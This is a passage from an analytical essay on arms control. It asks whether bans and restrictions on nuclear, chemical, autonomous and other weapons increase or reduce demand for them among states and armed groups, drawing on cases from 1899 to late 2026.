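Miller's reasoning suggests that American threats would be unlikely to make China give up advanced AI. China doesn't rely on American protection, has a huge economy and was funding its own chips well before 2022. Smaller states that rely on American technology are easier to influence. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations to keep its access to American chips, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

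## Why small states and armed groups seek restricted weapons

Miller's work on sanctions implies that weak, dependent states should be the easiest to dissuade from seeking a forbidden weapon. Many people expect the opposite. They argue that strong states write the rules to preserve their own advantage, and that a weak state that can't match them in ordinary arms can get deterrence or status from a forbidden weapon at a price it can afford.

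These premises may explain why a weak state wants a weapon, but a state with a weak army would want it even without a restriction. A restriction adds to demand only if it makes the weapon more attractive, and by enough to outweigh the penalties for breaking the rule. This might happen if the restriction makes the weapon a mark of great-power status, or if governments conclude from it that strong states forbid only what they fear.

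### Unequal rules

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is openly unequal. It accepts nuclear weapons in the five states that tested one before 1967 and forbids them to all other members, which in return get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate disarmament. India refused to join. A few months after its 1998 tests, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, published an essay calling the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". The unequal rules clearly bothered Indian leaders, although the prime minister's letter to President Clinton had cited China and Pakistan to justify the tests.

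Most governments that resent the inequality between the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and everyone else haven't tried to get nuclear weapons themselves. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that would ban the weapons for every country, including those five.

The first premise fits autonomous weapons poorly, because weaker states are asking for rules that stronger states resist. A News reports that 163 states backed a call in October 2026 to negotiate an instrument on these weapons, while major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate start on binding rules. The premise could still hold if the final text allowed autonomous weapons only to armies that had the resources for years of testing.

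The third premise leaves out the risk of being attacked while building a forbidden weapon. Suppose a strong enemy has a 2 per cent chance of attacking a weak state in any year, or about 45 per cent over 30 years. The yearly chance rises to 10 per cent while the state is building a bomb and falls to 0.5 per cent once it has one. The chance of an attack over the 30 years then drops to 36 per cent if the work takes three years, but rises to 61 per cent if it takes eight.

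Export controls that slow a programme can therefore make it too dangerous to start. But if a state already faces a 10 per cent chance of attack each year, building the bomb adds no danger, and finishing it at any point within the 30 years makes the state safer. Threats of force work best on governments that believe they will not be attacked if they comply.

### Libya, South Africa and Ukraine

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would dismantle its nuclear and chemical programmes. In return, it got an end to sanctions and normal relations with the West (Poor Toulabi, *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, 2021). In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. Before he died, leaders in North Korea and Iran had already drawn a lesson from Libya's disarmament. In March 2011 the North Korean foreign ministry called the 2003 deal a trick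 to disarm Libya before attacking it. Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, said Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and handed it to the West, and invited Iranians to compare Libya's position with their own.

The lesson is open to doubt, because Libya had made so little progress by 2003 that it might well have had no bomb in 2011 even if it had kept trying. Khamenei's government also accepted strict limits on its own programme four years after his speech.

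South Africa dismantled its six finished nuclear bombs in 1990 and 1991, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the deterrent had become unnecessary and was hindering the country's foreign relations. Some historians suspect that the white government also didn't want its successors to inherit the bombs. People who say disarmament is fatal seldom mention South Africa, probably because no foreign power attacked it afterwards.

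Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its soil when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow held the launch codes. In 1994 it agreed to give them up. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders but didn't promise to defend them, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Bill Clinton, who had pressed for the deal as US president, said in 2023 that Ukrainians didn't believe Russia would have invaded if Ukraine had kept the weapons. In October 2024 President Zelensky said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or an alliance, and that NATO was the only effective alliance he knew of. He then denied that Ukraine was seeking a bomb.

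Few states have more reason than Ukraine to resent a disarmament bargain, yet it stayed in the NPT and put its effort into drones. Part of the reason must be that it depends on Western arms, which a nuclear programme would have put at risk.

### North Korea

In a March 2026 speech, Kim Jong Un said the American war with Iran proved North Korea right to reject American "sweet talk" about disarming, according to a CNN report carried by Ada Derana (*Kim Jong Un says Iran war justifies North Koreas decision*, 2026). In June, he said that acting as a nuclear state was the only way to cope with an unpredictable world (AsiaOne, *Kim says North Korea will exercise its position as nuclear state*, 2026).

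Kim's remarks are good evidence of why he keeps the weapons, but not of why his country built them. The reactor that made North Korea's first plutonium started in 1986, and the government left the NPT in January 2003, eleven months before Libya's announcement. Kim also wants the United States to accept North Korea as a nuclear power before any talks, so status seems to matter to him as well as safety.

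The North Korean bomb was expensive. War on the Rocks cites Vipin Narang and Nicholas Miller, who argue that most academic theories predicted that such a poor and badly run state would fail to build one. North Korea also already had another deterrent in its artillery within range of Seoul. That artillery was a large part of the case against bombing North Korea's reactor when the Clinton administration considered it in 1994.

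### Iran in late 2026

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran kept its uranium enrichment below 4 per cent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Ferguson blames that withdrawal for freeing Iran to resume its nuclear work. By 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. Its nuclear work therefore increased after a restriction collapsed, but the United States also reimposed sanctions when it left, which may have provoked some of the increase.

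Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a larger war on 28 February 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that strikes that day killed Khamenei, who had declared nuclear weapons contrary to Islam. The Assembly of Experts, a clerical body, elected his son Mojtaba supreme leader on 8 March. Later that month, members of parliament introduced a bill to leave the NPT. The two sides signed a memorandum in June as a first step towards peace, but resumed strikes three weeks later, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026).

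On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts called for officials to examine withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing repeated threats and a loss of confidence in international institutions, according to Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*. One member of parliament, quoted in Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, said that after two attacks the treaty brought Iran "nothing but losses". Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, reports that the hardline Paydari Front objected to unequal rules that divide countries into haves and have-nots, and also argued that the wars had proved Iran's need for a deterrent.

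The war explains why calls to leave the treaty spread in Iran in 2026 much better than the treaty's inequality does, because Iran has lived under the same unequal terms since 1970. The restriction may still be partly to blame, since the United States and Israel presented their attacks partly as a way to stop an Iranian bomb. Using force to uphold the restriction seems to have made more Iranian politicians want to abandon it.

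Iran hadn't left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by late November. Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes the foreign ministry as saying that Iran remained a party and considered itself bound. In September Mohsen Rezaei, the head of the national security council, had said that Khamenei's ruling still stood and that withdrawal depended on Washington's behavior, according to Report's *Iran says US, Israeli actions could justify withdrawal from NPT* (2026). He also listed Iran's terms for ending the war, so some of the talk of withdrawal is probably bargaining.

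### The poor man's atomic bomb

In the 1980s American officials warned that poor countries would turn to chemical and biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Michael Horowitz and Vipin Narang tested this idea in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (2014). They counted 33 states that had sought chemical weapons between 1945 and 2000, and 16 that had sought biological ones. They then estimated how a state's nuclear status changed its chance of starting a chemical or biological programme in a given year.

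Horowitz and Narang found that states seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons were generally more likely to seek the other two kinds as well. States that got nuclear weapons became less interested in the other two, and some gave them up. Horowitz and Narang concluded that the popular idea of chemical and biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb" was largely right.

Poor Toulabi disputes both the data and how it has been interpreted. Many programmes are on the list because of American government claims that outsiders cannot check. Most nuclear states had chemical weapons before they had a bomb, so they could hardly start seeking them afterwards. Their apparent loss of interest in chemical weapons is therefore partly a statistical illusion.

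He traced the allegations back to their origins, compiled a shorter list of programmes and ran the test again. Having nuclear weapons no longer made a significant difference. He concludes that seeking them made no difference either, which slightly overstates his results. In the simpler of his two models of biological programmes, states seeking nuclear weapons were 2.6 times as likely to start one. The effect shrinks and loses significance once the model includes wealth, alliances and treaty membership.

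Neither study found that national income made much difference, which counts against a theory about poor countries. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all had chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. Rhodesia and apartheid South Africa wanted small quantities for assassinations and for fighting guerrillas. Poor Toulabi's more detailed comparison of cases found that rivals with stronger conventional forces, or with chemical or biological weapons of their own, mattered more often than nuclear-armed rivals. This supports the premise about military weakness but doesn't suggest that the ban helped create the demand.

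In his statistical test, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention were about 90 per cent less likely than other states to start a chemical programme, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention were about 80 per cent less likely to start a biological one. The selection problem probably exaggerates the difference, and the chemical treaty had been in force for only three years when the data ended. Even so, these figures would be strange if bans made the weapons much more tempting.

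Egypt says it will not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until Israel, which has nuclear weapons but doesn't admit it, joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Egypt gave up its own nuclear option when it ratified the NPT in 1981. Its officials argue that accepting another ban would deepen the imbalance with Israel and give away something they could trade for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which Egypt proposed in 1990.

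Egyptian forces used poison gas in Yemen from 1963, several years before Israel had its first bomb on most historians' dating, so Egypt's chemical programme didn't begin as a response to that bomb. Egypt denies having chemical weapons now, and outsiders don't know whether it has any. Unequal nuclear rules have kept Egypt out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there is little sign that they made it want more chemical weapons. Every other member of the Arab League has joined the convention despite Israel's bomb.

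### Protection as an alternative

If weak states arm because they feel unsafe, an ally can reduce their demand for weapons by promising to protect them. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, write that states go to great lengths to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, including offering such guarantees.

South Korea's interest in a nuclear bomb grew when American protection weakened or seemed likely to. President Park Chung-hee started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops. He dropped the French plutonium plant in 1976, as the previous section described, because the United States threatened, among other things, to damage the alliance. In 1977, President Carter's plan to withdraw the remaining ground troops revived talk of a Korean bomb. Carter suspended the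 withdrawal in 1979. An ally's guarantee reduces a state's need for a bomb, and the ally can also threaten to withdraw the guarantee if the state tries to build one.

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. American pressure stopped its plutonium work in the late 1970s, but the United States then ended its defence treaty with the island, and Taiwanese scientists quietly resumed. In 1988 one of the programme's senior scientists fled to the United States with evidence, and the Americans made Taiwan shut down the reactor. Taiwan seems to have still wanted the weapons after the first attempt to stop it, and American pressure blocked the programme after American protection had weakened.

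Statistical studies provide weaker evidence than the Korean case that security guarantees reduce demand for weapons. Neither Horowitz and Narang nor Poor Toulabi found that having a nuclear-armed ally significantly reduced a state's chance of seeking nuclear weapons. Poor Toulabi did find a drop of about 60 per cent in the chance of seeking biological weapons. States with such allies often have dangerous neighbours, which could hide some of the benefit.

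Security guarantees also have to be maintained. More than 70 per cent of South Koreans polled in recent years have said they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. When President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility in 2023, the United States offered closer consultation on nuclear planning, and he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT.

### Drones and open-weight models

No ban on autonomous weapons is in force, so nobody can yet be buying them because they are forbidden. Small actors have so far mostly bought simpler weapons. Ferguson reports that drones now cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, and that Ukrainian drones made more than 800,000 successful strikes in 2025. Jamming often cuts the radio link between drone and pilot, so companies began selling small modules that lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and steer the drone for the last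 few hundred metres without the pilot. In 2025 the drone software company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 of these modules. A drone fitted with one is still not an autonomous weapon, because a person picks the target.

Restrictions on aircraft sales contributed to Iran's drone industry. The United States stopped selling Iran aircraft after the 1979 revolution, and a United Nations embargo blocked most sales of combat aircraft from 2010 to 2020. Iran couldn't replace its ageing air force and invested in missiles and drones instead. Outside estimates put the cost of its Shahed attack drone at roughly $20,000 to $50,000. Iran substituted a cheap weapon that was easier to make at home, which is different from restriction increasing demand for the restricted weapon itself.

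In Sudan's civil war, the army has flown Turkish and Iranian drones. Investigators have identified Chinese-made drones used by its enemy, the Rapid Support Forces, and linked them to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming the group. In May 2025 the group's drones struck Port Sudan, hundreds of kilometres from the front. A United Nations embargo, which covers only the Darfur region, may have affected how the weapons arrived, but the reason for wanting them was surely their range. Most of these drones are steered by a remote pilot or fly to preset coordinates, and there is little public evidence that they choose their own targets.

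Armed groups started using drones when shops began to sell them. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from commercial models over Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In August 2025 a Colombian rebel faction used a drone in an attack on a police helicopter, and at least 12 officers died. The UN human rights office warned in 2026, according to A News, that autonomous weapons targeting people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get unless states prohibit them. This forecast is the opposite of the claim that restrictions backfire.

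Software may be the easier part to obtain. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it without permission. Ferguson points out that the website Hugging Face hosts thousands of open models and datasets. Once the files are public, developers can do little to enforce their rules. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model for intelligence work, although Meta's licence forbade military use. The researchers presumably chose Llama because it was good and free.

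Restrictions could still influence which models people use. A group that can't use a commercial chatbot to plan attacks has a reason to turn to an open-weight model, even if it would have preferred the chatbot. There is little public evidence that armed groups use open-weight models to fight, and their best-documented use of AI is propaganda.

Ferguson doubts that any of this will let weak actors match strong ones. He expects huge drone forces, directed by AI models in large data centres, to favour major powers, and he attributes the successes of Ukraine and Iran to their opponents' incompetence. If he is right, small actors could still buy cheap drones in large numbers and use them for harassment and local defence, but they would not become the equals of major powers.

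### Forbidden, or cheap and useful?

Forbidden weapons generally don't appeal to small states and armed groups more than legal weapons that do similar work. We would expect them to if prohibition created much of the demand.

| Weapon | Main restriction | Spread among small actors |
|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikov rifles | No ban, patchy export rules | Common in most civil wars |
| Small commercial drones | No ban, some export rules | Dozens of armed groups since about 2014 |
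| Radiological weapons | No dedicated treaty | Iraqi prototypes, no known adoption by an army |
| Chemical weapons | Use banned in 1925, possession from 1997 | Several states, very few armed groups |
| Nuclear weapons | NPT from 1970, export controls | A few poorer states, no armed groups |

The comparison is rough, because nuclear weapons would be rare among weak states and armed groups even without a treaty. Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are a better comparison because they need much less technology. The book *Death Dust* records that Iraq tested three prototypes in the mid-1980s and suggests that such a device may have seemed like a poor man's nuclear weapon. Iraq dropped the idea after disappointing tests. Although no dedicated ban existed, armies showed little interest in a weapon that worked badly.

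The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 is a test of how much forbidden weapons appeal to armed groups. The cult had trained chemists and a great deal of money, and the attack killed more than a dozen people. The attack made nerve gas famous, but very few armed groups copied it, and most went on using guns and explosives.

States sought and acquired precision-guided bombs without a ban to create the demand. In *Who Gets Smart?*, Horowitz and Kahn (2022) studied the spread of these bombs from 1960 to 2017 and explained it by countries' security, their form of government and their interest in precision to help them obey the laws of war.

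A future ban on autonomous weapons would allow a better test, because armed groups could choose between a banned autonomous drone and a nearly identical legal one that needs a pilot. If prohibition adds to a weapon's appeal, they should shift their purchases towards the autonomous drone after the ban, even where jamming is rare and the two drones cost the same.

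## Where restraint has held and where it has failed

If restrictions usually increased demand, governments would have bought more of most weapons after agreeing to limit them. Sometimes they did, but that doesn't always show that the restriction increased demand. An army may have ignored the rule and bought what it would have bought anyway.

### Bombing cities and sinking merchant ships

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years. They renewed the ban in 1907, although Germany and France stayed out. That year they also forbade the bombardment of undefended towns. A few weeks into the First World War, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. The delegates hadn't foreseen that a city might have soldiers and guns and still be helpless against aircraft. Germany used this gap in the rule in 1939, when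 it justified bombing Warsaw by arguing that the city had defences.

Britain and Germany avoided deliberate attacks on each other's cities for most of the first year of the Second World War, and Hitler kept the decision on "terror attacks" for himself. On 24 August 1940, German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin, and two weeks later Germany began the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that states find it harder to keep a rule that their own forces can break by accident.

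The rules on submarines failed because submarine crews could hardly obey them. Under the law of the sea, a warship could sink a merchant ship only after warning it and getting the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shell, and it had no room for another ship's crew. German captains mostly followed the rule in 1914. But Britain had been arming its merchant ships since 1913 and told them to fire on any submarine obviously chasing them, and by early 1917 Germany had abandoned the rule completely. Governments wrote it into new agreements in 1930 and 1936 anyway. Hitler ordered his submarine commanders to follow it on 3 September 1939 and was allowing exceptions within weeks. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

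Demand for bombers and submarines rose enormously. Britain built a large force of long-range bombers, and Germany built more than 1,000 submarines during the Second World War. But the rules probably did nothing to make these weapons more attractive, since they almost entirely covered how the weapons could be used, not how many a country could own. Governments wanted submarines to sink ships, and they wanted bombers because they believed, wrongly, that bombing would quickly break civilian morale.

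### Chemical weapons

The Hague conference of 1899 also banned gas, but only gas released from projectiles. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it, which the ban's wording allowed. By the end of the war the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning all use of gas in war, but it let states make and store the weapons. Many governments also reserved the right to reply in kind, which required having gas of their own. When the Second World War began, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had, or soon built up, tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. They hardly used it in battle, so the use of gas had fallen even though demand for it had risen.

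The United States signed the protocol but didn't ratify it until 1975, and in the meantime it built up stocks too, so the protocol probably didn't cause the stockpiling. Governments wanted gas because they expected their enemies to have it, and a ban on use doesn't remove that reason for buying a weapon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also bans possession and provides for inspections. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. This is limited evidence about demand, because Russia and the United States had owned more than nine tenths of the total and had agreed in 1990, before the convention existed, to stop production and make deep cuts.

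South Korea is a more informative case. It reportedly destroyed its chemical weapons by 2008, although its government has never said so publicly. North Korea has not joined the convention, and South Korea's defence ministry estimates that the North holds between 2,500 and 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. If restrictions lead frightened states to arm in secret, South Korea should have been one of the most likely to do so. American protection probably explains part of its restraint.

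Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its air force had used chlorine repeatedly and had dropped sarin in 2017, so Syria had either hidden some of its stock or made more. CNAS points out that Bashar al-Assad could use gas on his own people without fearing that they would retaliate with gas. The United States has also accused two other members. It said in 2024 that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops, and in 2025 that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons the year before. Both governments deny it.

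These cases test the argument about cheating fairly directly, because other members learned that the ban was being broken, and one of them, Ukraine, was apparently among the victims. There is no public evidence that Ukraine or any of Syria's neighbours started a chemical weapons programme in response. They may have thought gas wouldn't help them much against enemies with masks.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

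Supporters of the NPT often compare early forecasts with the number of countries that have nuclear weapons today. *Is the NPT unraveling?* begins with John F. Kennedy's warning in 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have a nuclear capacity. Later in the 1960s, many people expected 25 or 30 within a few decades. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

The comparison makes the treaty look more effective than it was. Kennedy expected 10 to 20 countries to have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964, but only five did. The treaty did not open for signature until 1968, so it cannot explain why his forecast failed. Building a bomb was evidently harder, or less attractive, than people assumed.

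SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, from a German research institute, counts more than 20 states that have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1970. Of these, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them now. India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea is the only member to have left it. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Some members tried, including Iraq, which ran a large secret programme in the 1980s.

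The selection problem affects all of this evidence, because some members never wanted the bomb, and a membership list doesn't distinguish them from those the treaty restrained. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that other members joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to get civilian nuclear technology, and then found that inspections made a weapons programme too risky. In a few countries, a new government may have regretted its predecessor's signature, but expelling the inspectors would have revealed its plans.

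Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to improve on these studies in 2016. They used countries' characteristics to estimate how likely each one was to have ratified the treaty in a given year, then compared years in which a country was a member with matched years in which a very similar country was not. The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. Pursuing nuclear weapons is close to what demand for them means, so on this estimate the treaty reduced demand by about five sixths.

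The main objection is that governments hide their interest in the bomb, so researchers cannot match countries on it. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and countries that look identical in the data are either keen, with a 7 per cent chance of pursuing the bomb each year, or uninterested, with a 1 per cent chance. To produce the whole gap that Fuhrmann and Lupu found, about 98 per cent of members but only 6 per cent of non-members would have to be uninterested. So sharp a division seems unlikely after the matching. But if keen countries had a 14 per cent chance and the rest had none, the same gap would appear if 8 per cent of members and 48 per cent of non-members were keen, which is easier to believe.

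Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. A much smaller one could still shrink the estimate a lot. Historians also disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, and there are so few of them that changing a handful of dates can alter the results. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. The treaty probably lowered demand among the countries it bound, though by less than five sixths.

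The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not lower demand for nuclear weapons among the five countries it recognized as nuclear-weapon states. The world had around 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986, almost all of them American or Soviet.

### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and in 1995 a Chinese arms company was advertising one for sale. Governments agreed to ban them that October, and the US Army cancelled its portable system the same month.

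The ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre think this helped, because negotiators didn't have to guess how the technology would develop. The ban also lets armies keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even though some could blind a person by accident.

The ban on blinding lasers didn't take effect until July 1998, so anyone who wanted them had almost three years to buy them, but there was no rush to do so. The Chinese company reportedly made only about 20 before it stopped. Armies had not yet come to rely on the weapon, and no large group of officers or manufacturers had a stake in it. Demand was close to zero before the ban and stayed there, so the ban could not have reduced it much.

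### Landmines and cluster munitions

Antipersonnel mines were cheap and very common, and armies had used them for decades. In 1980 governments agreed on rules to keep mines away from civilians, for instance by marking minefields. Many armies ignored the rules. By the mid-1990s an estimated 110 million mines were in the ground in 68 countries. Campaigners then pressed for a total ban, and 122 states signed one in 1997.

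Demand for antipersonnel mines fell substantially. More than 50 countries once made them, but by 2024 only about a dozen still did or reserved the right to. Legal exports almost stopped. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty destroyed over 53 million mines, including around a million each in Finland and Poland, which joined only in 2012. The United States, Russia and China never joined, though the United States stopped exporting mines in 1992 and limited its own use for years.

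In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the mine ban. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and their armed forces needed more freedom in how they defended the border. Finland followed in April. Its president, Alexander Stubb, argued that the country had an aggressive neighbour that had never joined the treaty and was using mines ruthlessly. All five withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

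Ukraine joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2006. In July 2025 it said it was suspending the treaty, although its terms don't allow suspension. Ukraine had accepted American mines in 2024, and Human Rights Watch had found evidence that Ukrainian forces scattered banned mines around the city of Izium in 2022.

The withdrawals do not show that the ban backfired, because these governments were responding to a change in Russia's behaviour between 2012 and 2025, and said so. They also left openly, with six months' notice, instead of rearming in secret. Leaving does not necessarily mean buying mines, either. Poland, Lithuania and Finland intend to produce them, but Estonia's defence minister said in March 2025 that his country had no plans to acquire any. Some of the coming purchases will only replace what Poland and Finland destroyed, so orders will rise more than demand.

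Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the mine ban treaty, arguing that the stigma against mines was worth protecting. Its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long.

The ban on cluster munitions followed in 2008. These weapons scatter small bomblets, many of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. Observers have found no case of a member using them since joining, and members have destroyed all the stocks they declared. Among non-members, Russia has used them heavily in Ukraine, and in 2023 the United States began sending them to Ukraine, which has also used them. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty.

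Some of the demand for cluster munitions moved to permitted substitutes. The treaty's definition leaves out shells that release fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet is heavy, can detect a single target and disarms itself. Australia insisted on this exception to keep a German-made anti-tank shell. Even the US Army, which isn't bound by the treaty, replaced the bomblets in one of its main rockets with a warhead that scatters tungsten fragments. The fragments are just as deadly when the rocket lands, but they leave nothing behind that could explode later. The ban was meant to protect civilians from unexploded bomblets, so this substitution served that purpose.

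### American and Russian missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres but did not cover missiles fired from ships and aircraft. The United States scrapped the land-based version of its Tomahawk cruise missile and kept buying the naval one.

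In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, had built a large force of such missiles. The United States and Russia have both since returned to these weapons. The US Army took launchers for land-based Tomahawks to the Philippines in 2024, and that November Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Demand for the missiles was low for most of the treaty's life and rose around the time it ended. In Russia's case, at least, demand rose before the treaty ended and helped to end it.

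New START, signed in 2010, limited each side's longer-range weapons to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Some of the demand moved to things the treaty didn't cover before it took effect. To win votes in the Senate, the Obama administration promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. *The Ratification Premium*, which examines how American presidents get arms treaties approved, argues that this is typical of dovish presidents, whose cuts in the weapons a treaty covers are partly offset by increases in what it leaves out.

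Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits. If uncertainty about compliance were enough to make states arm, Russia and the United States should have started adding warheads then. Experts quoted in Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* said each could deploy hundreds more within a couple of years.

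As far as outsiders can tell, neither side did so while the treaty lasted. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites estimates of about 1,700 deployed warheads on each side. That is roughly at the limit, because the treaty counted each bomber as carrying one warhead however many it could carry. But American officials reported that Russia might have gone slightly over for parts of 2024, and President Trump said it was "grossly" violating the treaty. Satellites can still count missile silos and submarines, though not the warheads inside them, so each side still had some information about the other's forces.

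New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but Trump never formally replied. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's head of arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate, given China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons. China has about 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030. *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) reports that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the United States wanted to be free to use its reserve capacity, by which he presumably meant stored warheads that it could load onto missiles.

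Both explanations are self-serving, but Gatilov's has some support. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to reopen missile tubes that the US Navy had closed on its submarines to comply with New START. It barred the navy from spending the money before March 2026, when the treaty would no longer apply. So the treaty held back work that the United States was prepared to pay for. China's growth would probably have created that demand even without the treaty.

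Since New START expired, the two governments have mostly talked about holding negotiations. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal agreement to take no drastic steps for six months while they discussed a successor. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source as saying there was no dialogue and Russia saw no point in further proposals.

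On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Their statement contained no steps towards limits. Trump said China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building. Xi left out China's usual demand that Russia and the United States make deep cuts before it joins any arms control talks. Without inspections or data exchanges, it will be hard to tell from outside whether Russia or the United States has begun loading more warheads.

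### The record side by side

The table shows what happened to demand after each restriction, which isn't always what the restriction caused. It includes several cases from earlier sections.

| Restriction | Demand for the weapon afterwards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hague rules on bombing, 1899 and 1907 | Rose, for unrelated reasons | Major powers built bomber forces between the wars |
| Rules on submarine attacks, 1907 to 1936 | Rose, for unrelated reasons | Germany built over 1,000 submarines in the Second World War |
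| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Moved | Fewer battleships, more heavy cruisers |
| Geneva Protocol on gas, 1925 | Rose, though use fell | Large stockpiles in the Second World War, including in the United States, which hadn't ratified |
| Nuclear test bans, 1963 and 1996 | Moved underground, later fell | About 1,500 underground tests, then very few after 1998 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Fell among the countries it bound | Members about a sixth as likely to pursue the bomb, probably an overestimate of the effect |
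| SALT I, 1972 | Moved | More warheads on each missile |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Rose in the Soviet Union | A huge secret programme with several other causes |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Fell, then recovered | Two complete arsenals destroyed, new missiles from the 2010s |
| Blinding laser ban, 1995 | Stayed near zero | No army seems to have adopted them |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Fell | All declared stocks destroyed, proven cheating by Syria |
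| Mine ban, 1997 | Fell, then partly recovered | From over 50 producers to about a dozen, five withdrawals in 2025–26 |
| Cluster munition ban, 2008 | Fell among members, partly moved | No recorded use by members, permitted substitutes |
| New START, 2010 | Stayed at the limit, partly moved | About 1,550 counted warheads each, more money for laboratories and factories |

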